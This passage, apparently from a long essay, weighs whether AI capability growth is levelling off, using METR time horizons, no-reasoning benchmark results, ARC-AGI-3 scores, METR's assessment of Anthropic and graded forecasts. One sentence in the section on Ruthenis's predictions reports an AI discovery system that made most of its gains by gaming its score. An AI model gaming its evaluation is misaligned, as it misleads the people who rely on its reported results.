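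However, fixing poor planning may not always require a smarter model. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) tested agents in environments with fixed, fully known rules. Agents that chose whatever looked best at each step went wrong early and rarely recovered. When the software made the same model look ahead and compare whole sequences of actions, it stayed on course much longer and recovered more often. But looking ahead is easy when the rules are known, and an agent advising on a company merger can't reliably predict what the other side will do.

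METR's results also count against the strongest form of the objection. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Agents could hardly have progressed from tasks of minutes to tasks of hours without planning somewhat better. But part of that growth was easier than it looks, because Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Their analysis implies that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

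The tasks were also tidy. Kwa, West and colleagues scored the longer ones on a 16-point messiness scale, based on features such as unclear goals and poor feedback. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, especially when they had to seek out information or work without clear feedback. The trend over time was fairly similar for tidier and messier tasks, which suggests that progress was not limited to the tidiest work, although the comparison covers only the lower half of the scale.

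Witkin argues that METR should have made the results on messier tasks its headline. That would have given a lower figure, but a lower figure alone can't show whether progress on messy work is slower. METR also found that agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

Longer tasks will make measurement harder. Lee notes that in work lasting weeks, goals can change and people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR's tasks also include no continuing exchange with a human colleague, so METR cannot say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives.

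## Whether large jumps have occurred since 2024

Time horizons could keep doubling without any single model standing out from the others. Forecasters who expect general ability to rise only a little make a stronger prediction, which is that no large jump will occur. Four results from 2026 may contradict them. Each uses a different measure, so it helps to convert them to the same unit where possible. A model's lead over the earlier trend, in months, is

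months ahead = 12 × (score − trend score) / (trend's rise per year).

If an index has been rising by 12 points a year, a new model that scores 6 points above the trend line is six months ahead of the trend.

One model isn't enough to tell what kind of change has taken place. If later models return to the trend line, the first was an outlier. If they stay 6 points above it, there was a one-time jump, and if the gap keeps growing, progress has become faster. The last two are easy to confuse at first, because a company that improves at 1.5 times the old rate will also be 6 points above the line after a year. Epoch AI found both a jump and faster progress when reasoning models arrived.

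### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public at the time. The company tracks its models with the AECI, its own version of the ECI, which combines internal and public benchmarks. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of eight earlier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, about five months ahead of the trend.

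Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the same line. That is less than a month of progress and within the normal error. Mythos Preview was still the stronger model, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic had lost what it gained with Mythos Preview. Anthropic also had little time between the two announcements to use Mythos Preview in developing Opus 4.7, although its staff had probably been using Mythos Preview for a while before it was announced.

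Anthropic also estimated how much faster its progress had become, but the estimate depended heavily on where the new trend began. Starting it at Opus 4.5 gives an increase from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the old rate, while starting it at Opus 4.6 gives an increase from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3 times. The second estimate depends on little more than the difference between two models announced two months apart, so a single strong model could account for it.

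The cause of the jump is uncertain. Anthropic credited its human researchers but gave no details. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than the Opus series. Outsiders have guessed at its number of parameters, and one guess is ten trillion, but these are only rumours. If the leak was accurate, part of the jump may have been a one-time gain from training a bigger model. This would also explain why Opus 4.7, from the older series, was back on the trend line. Supporters of the continued-growth view could then count Mythos Preview as evidence that larger pretraining runs still produce gains, but they would need confirmed figures for the computation used to train it.

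Five months is also an estimate on Anthropic's own scale, the AECI. If the company had worked harder on the abilities that its internal benchmarks test, the AECI would overstate the improvement.

### Answering without a chain of thought

A model that must answer at once can't make up for weak ability by thinking longer or using tools. Its no-reasoning time horizon is therefore the nearest thing researchers have to a measure of ability within a single answer. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, summarized the first large study of it, a June 2026 paper called *Think Fast*. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.)

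The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks with more than 30,000 questions. The subjects included mathematics, programming, general knowledge and tool use. The models could not write any reasoning before they answered. The team then estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, and fitted the same kind of curve that METR uses. They had real human times for some questions, but relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for many.

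GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval 167 to 691 days). To check this without human times, the team also measured each question's difficulty by how many reasoning tokens o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, needed to solve it. By that measure, the horizon doubled every 437 days.

Ward and colleagues compared this with an earlier estimate that the horizon on software tasks doubled every 182 days when models could reason in writing. The two trends diverged after GPT-4 because most of the later gains came from written reasoning. Up to the spring of 2026, ability within a single answer grew much more slowly than what models could do with time to think, as the sufficiency view would predict. But it had not levelled off, and the team forecast a single-answer horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

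### GPT-6 Astra's rerun

The team repeated most of the tests on GPT-6 Astra in September, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives the results. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Test, with no written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
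| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. It improved most on questions that need several steps in sequence. In one test, the model has to look up an item in a list, which leads to another item, and so on. Astra followed chains of ten links perfectly without writing any of them down.

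These scores were hard to turn into a time horizon because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the set had few long questions that it might fail. The team fitted the usual curve to the 31 benchmarks with the shortest answers and got a horizon of two and a half hours, with a confidence interval that began at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper limit.

The team therefore added results from ten imaginary, harder benchmarks. It assumed that their tasks would take people between 2 and 96 hours and that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to an hour. The team settled on a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated 30 minutes from mathematics questions alone.

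The estimate depends considerably on how many benchmarks are invented. Adding only three, at 4, 8 and 16 hours, gives a median of 43 minutes, with an interval from 10 minutes to about 5 hours. Adding twenty that start at one hour gives 13 minutes. The team also left out the saturated benchmarks instead of inventing new ones, which gave 9 minutes. That figure is probably too low, because this method discards the tests on which Astra did best.

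One reader asked why the team assumed complete failure on the invented tests when its own curve predicted better results. The team replied that the curve was based on little information about long tasks, and that Astra still did badly on some much shorter ones, including sudoku and KenKen number puzzles. The assumption artificially limits the estimate, so the 19-minute figure is partly a judgement about tests that nobody has run, although it is reasonable to doubt that a model could do days of work in a single answer.

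Astra was roughly two and a half to four years ahead of the earlier forecast, under which models would reach 15 minutes in early 2029 and 40 minutes in late 2030. Even at 8 minutes, the bottom of the range, it would be about a year and a half ahead, compared with five months for Mythos Preview.

These leads are less precise than they look, because the interval for GPT-5.5's estimate ran from less than a minute to about an hour, which covers all of Astra's likely range. The scores on individual tests are better evidence, since both models answered much the same questions. The team changed the instructions for Astra, telling it to recall the answer immediately without planning or checking, which may have helped it somewhat, and gave it only one attempt at each question instead of eight. Neither change seems likely to explain a rise from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2.

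Astra's improvement was also uneven. Among the benchmarks that still gave a usable horizon, Astra's ranged from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for a test of monitoring other AI agents, with a median of two or three minutes. With the invented benchmarks included, its horizon at an 80% success rate was about a minute and a half. A model can answer some questions that take people 20 minutes and still fail many that take them two minutes.

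A further experiment suggests that Astra was not just remembering answers. The team added a list of numbers, counting up from 1, to the end of each question. The numbers contained no information about the question, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute before it answered. With 500 numbers, the score in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. Extra computation shouldn't help a model that has only memorized the answers. On several other tests, however, adding numbers did little or nothing.

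The gains could still fit the plateau view, because OpenAI may have trained Astra on shortened versions of earlier models' long solutions. That would make its single answers much better on familiar kinds of question, including grid puzzles that have been public for years, without a similar gain on unfamiliar ones. Researchers would need new types of puzzle that no company could have practised on to settle this. For now, this is the strongest of the four results as evidence of a jump in general ability, because the gains are so broad.

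### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be such a test. It places a model in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to act to find out the rules and the goal. People can solve every environment. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

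These gains can't be converted into months of progress, because the test was new and had no earlier trend. The rise may also have been less sudden than it looks. The score rose by about 30 points between March and July and by about 33 between July and September. On the logistic scale that capability indexes use, the first gain is more than three times as large as the second (4.5 units against 1.4), because a rise from almost no success to some success counts for much more than an equal rise in the middle of the range. A steadily improving model's score can therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

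Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what information it receives. The foundation's standard harness is the same for every company's models. The other let Astra use features OpenAI had designed for managing its context, the text a model can refer to as it works. The model was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points came from the harness.

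The foundation uses 62.7% for comparisons with other models, which is the right figure for judging whether models themselves have improved. The higher score is more useful for judging what a company can do with a model. Managing context better helps in a long game and requires no gain in general ability.

Even on the standard harness, scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, which is strong evidence that models can cope with unfamiliar rules. The rise is weaker evidence of a jump in general ability, because companies that know the style of the test can train their models on similar games.

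### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fourth case concerns a whole company rather than one model. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

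METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, examining Anthropic's internal records and holding about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR did not accept payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the assessors did not test the unreleased models themselves.

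The main public evidence is the AECI, which from October 2025 rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). A year of improvement at that rate puts a company about 11 months ahead of where it would have been at the old rate, or 6 to 22 months ahead across the confidence interval.

That interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. If the estimate were 1.1, Anthropic's lead would be about one month.

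METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low in the main analysis, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause progress to speed up. Anthropic could still have used much more computation every year, as long as the amount grew at about the same rate as before.

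METR guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of AI's share. Brinsa recounts that one researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor, while another said AI had made it practical to try many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to program.

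In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This was twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Employees who answered with a quick reaction to a message had little reason to calculate carefully, and someone who finishes her own work faster may still have to wait for an experiment to run.

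Researchers also disagree about how much such productivity gains speed up progress. Anthropic had estimated earlier in the year that its staff would need to become about 40 times as productive to double its overall pace. Greenblatt thought a fourfold increase in productivity would raise the pace to 1.75 times. If employees really were 12 times as productive, the pace would be well above double by Greenblatt's conversion and much lower by Anthropic's.

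Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the effect of coding agents on researchers' output from the amount of code merged at Anthropic, to avoid relying on self-reports. Contributors there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output. He presented this as his own opinion and noted that some of his colleagues disagreed. His assumption is doubtful because agents often write verbose code. A company's progress also depends on more than its researchers' output.

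Outsiders can't settle these disagreements because they haven't seen most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not public, and METR reported that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

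His argument may justify secrecy, but readers then have to take METR's judgement on trust. That judgement is probably more reliable than Anthropic's own account would be, since Anthropic did not control METR's conclusions, and METR judged that a report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration. But METR's staff did not all agree, even after seeing the evidence.

The result is also limited in scope, because the AECI consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to verify. METR was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader and less well-specified work. It also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But it thought the AECI had sometimes understated growth in what models could do in practice.

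### One jump or a steeper trend

Readers can interpret the same AECI scores in at least three ways. If they look only at the models Anthropic has released, they can argue that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and that the slope stayed the same before and after it. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, called this a valid claim, although he was always sceptical of it. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

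He thought the unreleased models ruled it out. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and METR's estimate was higher because it included newer internal models. The Indian Express lists three of these, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. METR's case against a single jump therefore depends on very few models that nobody outside the company can test.

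The trend may depend on even fewer models than it seems. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways with the help of Claude Opus 5.5, and noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as two released models. He inferred that each unreleased version came from the same pretrained model as the released model with the same date. If so, the unreleased versions are not independent evidence about the trend. They scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than their released counterparts, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

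dprkay still accepted that a jump alone did not fit the full data. He favoured a combination, with a substantial jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This reading seems at least as plausible as METR's single change of slope. It would mean that AI progress at Anthropic both jumped and sped up, but that the lasting acceleration was smaller than the headline figure.

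On the third reading, the slope did steepen, but for a different reason. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of notes, nostalgebraist traced the rough doubling of the ECI's slope in 2024 mainly to OpenAI. The slope for Anthropic's models did not roughly double until late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic had benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, and that nobody had credited coding agents when the same thing happened at OpenAI.

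This explanation accounts for why OpenAI did not speed up a second time. Its researchers also rely heavily on coding agents, so we might expect a second speedup there if agents had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR believes other factors mattered in late 2025, which is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began. METR and nostalgebraist differ more on what has sustained it since. If better agents are now the main cause, Anthropic's slope should keep getting steeper as agents improve. If the cause was a delayed change in training methods, the slope should stay about the same and eventually flatten.

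If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, Anthropic's gains came from post-training, which the original forecast expected to drive progress, though perhaps not at this speed. If METR's is right, ordinary improvements in models have begun to speed up later ones, and a prediction of slow, incremental progress becomes much harder to defend.

### The ECI over the same period

The public index, ECI, shows little sign of a jump after spring 2026. The best score rose from 162 in April 2026 to 167 in September, a rate of about 12 points a year. That is slower than the rise from 150 to 162 between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and April 2026, which was about 18 points a year. GPT-6 Astra was not above the recent trend on this measure, although it looked years ahead when it had to answer without reasoning.

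Both results can be correct. The ECI generally measures what a model can achieve with a chain of thought. If GPT-5.5 could already solve a puzzle after ten minutes of written reasoning, solving it at once makes Astra faster and cheaper but doesn't raise its score. Astra's advantage should matter more on problems so long that earlier models ran out of time or lost track of what they were doing, but the index has few of those.

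An average over many benchmarks also rises little after a large gain on one of them, especially when leading models are already close to full marks on others. It leaves out unreleased models too, so a company could be months ahead internally while the public trend looks ordinary. The modest rise in the ECI therefore doesn't prove that nothing unusual happened. But a jump that hardly moves an index of many tasks is less general than the ARC-AGI-3 scores alone would suggest.

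Records of real work could help decide between the measures. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly after June, a period that includes the months around Astra's release. But he leaves out Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's.

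## Forecasts of a plateau and how they have fared

The measures give different results for 2026, so which forecasts look accurate depends on the measure used. Still, several people have made dated predictions specific enough to check.

Kokotajlo wrote his forecasts in August 2021 and reviewed them in a 2026 interview with Asterisk. Ruthenis published his in March 2025, and was the only forecaster considered here who expected general ability to level off. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt expected fairly steady growth. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made predictions in January 2026 and within two months wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that some of them were much too conservative. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that Kokotajlo's later scenario, AI 2027, had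 predicted faster progress than occurred.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | 2024: no substantially bigger models | Companies worked on efficiency but trained some bigger models | Partly right |
| | 2024: models that write notes to themselves often drift into gibberish | OpenAI previewed o1 in September | Too pessimistic |
| | 2024: the chip shortage eases | It got worse, especially for memory | Wrong |
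| | 2025: running models for longer matters more than making them bigger | Reasoning models and agents led progress | Right |
| | 2025: agents learn their skills from games | They learned from mathematics, coding and web research | Right about agents, wrong about the training |
| | 2026: assistants do serious economic work | They do | Right |
| | 2026: AI propaganda has split the internet into rival territories | No such split | Wrong |
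| | 2026: world economic growth has not sped up | AI's contribution is small and hard to measure | Unclear |
| Ruthenis, March 2025 | GPT-5 is a smaller advance than GPT-4.5 was | On trend on the ECI, but a disappointment to the public | Depends on the measure |
| | Models probably beat FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025 | They did not | Too early |
| | Rival views look much less likely by the end of 2025 | Agents improved sharply in late 2025 | Wrong |
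| | Reports of autonomous discovery prove misleading | Proof checkers confirmed new results in mathematics | Wrong in mathematics |
| | No autonomous "10x engineers" by the 2030s | Agents complete months of easily checked work | Too early to grade |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Time horizons double about every 170 days for two years | About every 3.5 months in 2025 | Too slow so far |
| Cotra, January 2026 | A 50% time horizon of 24 hours by December | 12 hours by February | Probably too low |
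| AI 2027, April 2025 | Rapid progress in 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace | Too fast |

### Kokotajlo's pause in scaling

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then took this back and listed some misses. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) gives a fuller count, which is less flattering but still impressive. It graded 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The share that was fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as we would expect when each year of a story builds on the last.

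His worst errors about technology concerned chips. He expected companies to build new factories quickly, partly because AI would help design the chips, but most of the factories were late. He also predicted a new chip shortage for 2026. Chips are in short supply, but the earlier shortage had never ended.

Whether forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth have held up depends on how growth is measured. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated in April that AI made up around 0.5% of American GDP, excluding investment. He thought AI might add about one percentage point to growth that year if AI companies' revenue doubled or tripled by December. He warned that official statistics could miss much of this because they measure improvements in quality poorly. Kokotajlo now thinks he slightly underestimated how far AI would spread through the economy.

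### Ruthenis's predictions

According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-5 was "bang on the existing capabilities trend", but the public thought it was a flop. By the ECI, Ruthenis's prediction looks too pessimistic. It looks more accurate on OpenAI's perplexity graph, because GPT-4.5 stands out there as better than the models released just before and after it, but Ruthenis had rejected perplexity as a measure.

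He also expected only subtle improvements from GPT-6, which he imagined as a model about 10,000 times larger in scale, trained by 2029. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much computation GPT-6 Astra used, so it doesn't test his view about scale. But its scores without written reasoning are evidence against his expectation that a model called GPT-6 would be only subtly better.

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis called FrontierMath "not that difficult" and mostly expected models to beat it within ten months, though he allowed that it might survive for years. That forecast was too optimistic about AI. Because he already expected models to do well on the test, a high score would not have changed his bearish view.

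The progress of agents is harder for him to explain. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them slop and thought they needed another decade of work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. According to 80,000 Hours, tens of thousands of others reacted similarly to Claude Opus 4.5. Yet 80,000 Hours could find no progress on any of the supposed obstacles, such as the inability to keep learning after release. Enthusiasm is weak evidence, as Ruthenis had warned. But agents became far more useful without the ingredient they were supposedly missing, which is a problem for any forecast of a plateau that depends on one.

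Ruthenis had also examined three early reports of AI making discoveries. In one, most of the improvements came from the system gaming its score. In another, he argued, scientists had chosen a problem they knew was ready to be solved, then picked the correct hypothesis from several the AI offered. Cotra wrote in August 2026, using a list an AI model had compiled for her, that agents had since settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions. Formal proof checkers verified the answers, so nobody had to judge which ones were correct. People may still have chosen questions that were ready to be solved, so part of Ruthenis's objection remains.

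### Forecasts that were too low or too high

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. METR's set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. By March, Cotra expected the horizon to pass 100 hours by December. She doubted that METR could make new tasks of the same kind fast enough to measure it, so her original forecast may never be scored exactly.

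Her other predictions did better. She chose five fields and named two tasks in each, one she gave AI an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one she gave 20%. Those odds imply five successes by December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2), or about three by mid-August at a steady rate. She scored the list as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), and AI had completed, or probably completed, about four of the ten tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem in the year's mathematical olympiad, and probably made a simple visual novel. It had also proved results good enough for a top journal, though it might not have been able to write the papers.

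She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead of her predictions, while video and logistics were roughly on schedule. No agent had come close to organizing a wedding for 100 guests. She noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

Greenblatt made similar errors. Doubling every 170 days would multiply the time horizon by about 4.4 in a year, but doubling every 3.5 months multiplies it by about 11. He had also expected the time horizon on easily checked software projects to be about four times METR's figure, but in April 2026 he estimated it at about 20 times and thought more than 100 times was plausible. At the start of the year he had expected AI to advance a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but he reversed that forecast within months. Anthropic's index appears to support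 the reversal, while Epoch AI's shows no clear change of pace.

AI 2027 shows that forecasts can also overestimate progress. At 65% of its pace, a year of the scenario's events would take about 18 months. But whether progress has lagged the scenario depends on the comparison. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the forecasters' own model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on their published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the scenario's $18 billion, while AI Futures Project found the company's valuation behind schedule.

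Forecasters have mostly underestimated revenue and progress on work that a program can check. They have been more accurate, or too optimistic, about practical tasks that involve other people.

### Why a rising trend can't rule out a plateau

80,000 Hours points out that people have predicted since 2022 that AI progress would plateau, and that it hasn't. These failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust the arguments behind them, but a weaker reason to expect the trend to continue, because growth can look almost the same whether or not it is about to slow.

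Suppose the best model's time horizon is 1, 2, 4 and 7.7 hours at four successive half-yearly measurements. Two curves fit these figures to within about 4%. One is an exponential, 2ⁿ, where n is the number of half-years since the first measurement. The other is an S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours:

horizon = 100 / (1 + 99 × 2⁻ⁿ).

| Half-years since the start | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) |
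|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 39.3 |
| 7 | 128 | 56.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 72.1 |

The curves are only 13% apart after two years, but after four the exponential is more than three times as high. In general, if the exponential has reached E and the ceiling is K, the S-curve falls short of the exponential by a fraction of about E/(K + E), so the gap is only 9% when the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. A single estimate that imprecise could hardly distinguish the curves even after three and a half years, when they differ by a factor of 2.3. Results from many models would help, but nobody can tell from the early points how high a distant ceiling is.

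Some current trends certainly have a ceiling. 80,000 Hours calculated that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized rate of 8,400% in the first half of 2026. If that continued, the company's revenue would equal world economic output in early 2028. The growth must slow before then, but the revenue figures don't show when.

The same problem affects claims that a plateau has begun. A few disappointing releases could mark the top of an S-curve or a short gap before the next method brings further gains. The reports of late 2024 turned out to describe such a gap. To do better than guess, a forecaster needs to know which inputs have been driving progress and whether their supply can keep growing.

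### A gain that reinforcement learning can bring only once

One likely driver since 2024 is that companies have changed how they divide their computation. Suppose a developer raises the share of its training computation spent on reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% over two years, while its total training computation grows fourfold each year. Computation for reinforcement learning then grows by a factor of 50 × 4 × 4 = 800, or about 28 times a year. If the share then stays at 50%, computation for reinforcement learning grows only fourfold a year. Raising the share to 100% would double it once more, the equivalent of six months of growth at that rate, but would leave nothing for pretraining.

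If each tenfold increase in the budget brings the same improvement, as OpenAI's charts for o1 suggested, then reinforcement learning's yearly contribution is proportional to the number of tenfold increases per year. That number is log₁₀(28), or about 1.45, in the first period and log₁₀(4), or about 0.6, in the second. The contribution would fall by almost 60% even though the budget was still growing fourfold a year.

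The real shares are mostly secret, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly when this gain will run out. Greenblatt had forecast a slower 2026 partly because he thought 2025 was unusually fast. Reinforcement learning had offered easy gains, he thought, and companies were letting models spend more on each task relative to what a person would cost. In April he wrote on Redwood Research's blog that both factors still mattered moderately, but that others now outweighed them.

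One of those was the growth in pretraining that he expected for 2026. He guessed that Claude Mythos Preview had used around 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in training. If he is right, a second source of progress was growing just as the first began to slow. Better training problems and algorithms could also produce more improvement from the same amount of computation.

A slowdown of this kind would not undo earlier gains. If time horizons double every 3.5 months for two years and then go back to doubling every seven months, they will still be about 11 times as long as if they had doubled every seven months throughout.

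### Chips, money and data

After that, the growth of reinforcement learning depends on the growth of total computation, which is also limited. The machines that print advanced chips are extremely complex, and 80,000 Hours reports that the number in operation is growing by only about 20% a year. The world's computing capacity for AI has been tripling every year. The remaining factor of 2.5 must come from better chips, better use of the machines, or giving AI a larger share of their output. AI's share of that output can't exceed 100%, and neither can reinforcement learning's share of computation.

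Prices already show the strain on computing supply. The cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but the rent for an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. A shortage of electricity would also delay data centres, no matter how many chips a company had bought.

AI investment is large even for the biggest companies. Greenblatt put it at around $650 billion for 2026, or 2% of American GDP. Three more doublings would take it to about 16%, before allowing for economic growth. 80,000 Hours used a figure of $600 billion and estimated that investors would need about that much revenue each year to earn a good return. It expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to exceed $200 billion by December. If demand keeps old chips in use for seven or eight years, their owners will have longer to recover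 the cost.

Training data may also run short. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* cites an Epoch AI estimate that developers will exhaust general-purpose text between 2026 and 2032. Companies would then have to collect or generate data for particular skills, and models would improve unevenly, depending on which skills the companies chose.

Greenblatt expects the growth of computation to start slowing within about three years of April 2026, because of limits on chip production or on investors' willingness to pay. Suppose that the time horizon doubles every seven months while computation grows fourfold a year, and that each doubling of the horizon requires the same multiple of computation. If computation only doubled each year, the horizon would double every 14 months. Going from 12 hours to a working month of 160 hours would then take a little over four years instead of a little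 over two. The assumption that each doubling requires the same multiple is crude, but the example shows how a slowdown could delay long tasks by years without stopping progress.

### What could offset slower growth in computation

Computation is only one source of progress. Greenblatt guessed that 60% to 80% of progress came from better algorithms. If we take 70% and halve the contribution of everything else, overall progress slows by 15%. An extra speed-up of about 1.18 times would cancel that out. In April 2026, he estimated that AI tools were already speeding up overall progress by about that much, 1.15 to 1.2 times, although they made engineers at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast. METR's October assessment of Anthropic suggests a larger effect at that company. However, researchers also need computation to test new algorithms, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

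Time horizons could also lengthen for reasons that have little to do with computation. Cotra observed that very few jobs are a single task lasting a year. Most big software projects consist of pieces that take a few weeks each and that a team can work on in parallel. If agents could reliably do 80 hours of work, some might act as managers and hand out the pieces, and the time horizon, measured in human working time, would rise sharply. She doubted this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could itself take two months. A reader of a related article objected that junior programmers who can finish a feature in several weeks can't necessarily lead a large project. If Cotra's mechanism did work, the time horizon could grow faster without any gain in general ability.

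In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed five indicators that would help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a one-time gain. Todd suspected that Anthropic had only caught up on some measures, or had made an increase in the size of its training run that was too large to repeat, since Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor.

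The indicators have since been mixed. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% time horizon of about six hours. METR later estimated three hours, which is still about three times the horizon of Opus 4.6. The next releases were not above trend on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's revenue kept accelerating into the summer and the price of computation kept rising, although both measure demand for AI more directly than its rate of improvement. The last indicator Todd listed was whether a better estimate of how much AI helps researchers would appear. METR's assessment is the best so far, and it points towards acceleration.

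### Current forecasts

Most of the recent forecasts are about when AI will automate AI research. Cotra and Greenblatt use a milestone called parity, the point at which a company would lose less by dismissing all its human researchers than by going back to the AI of 2020.

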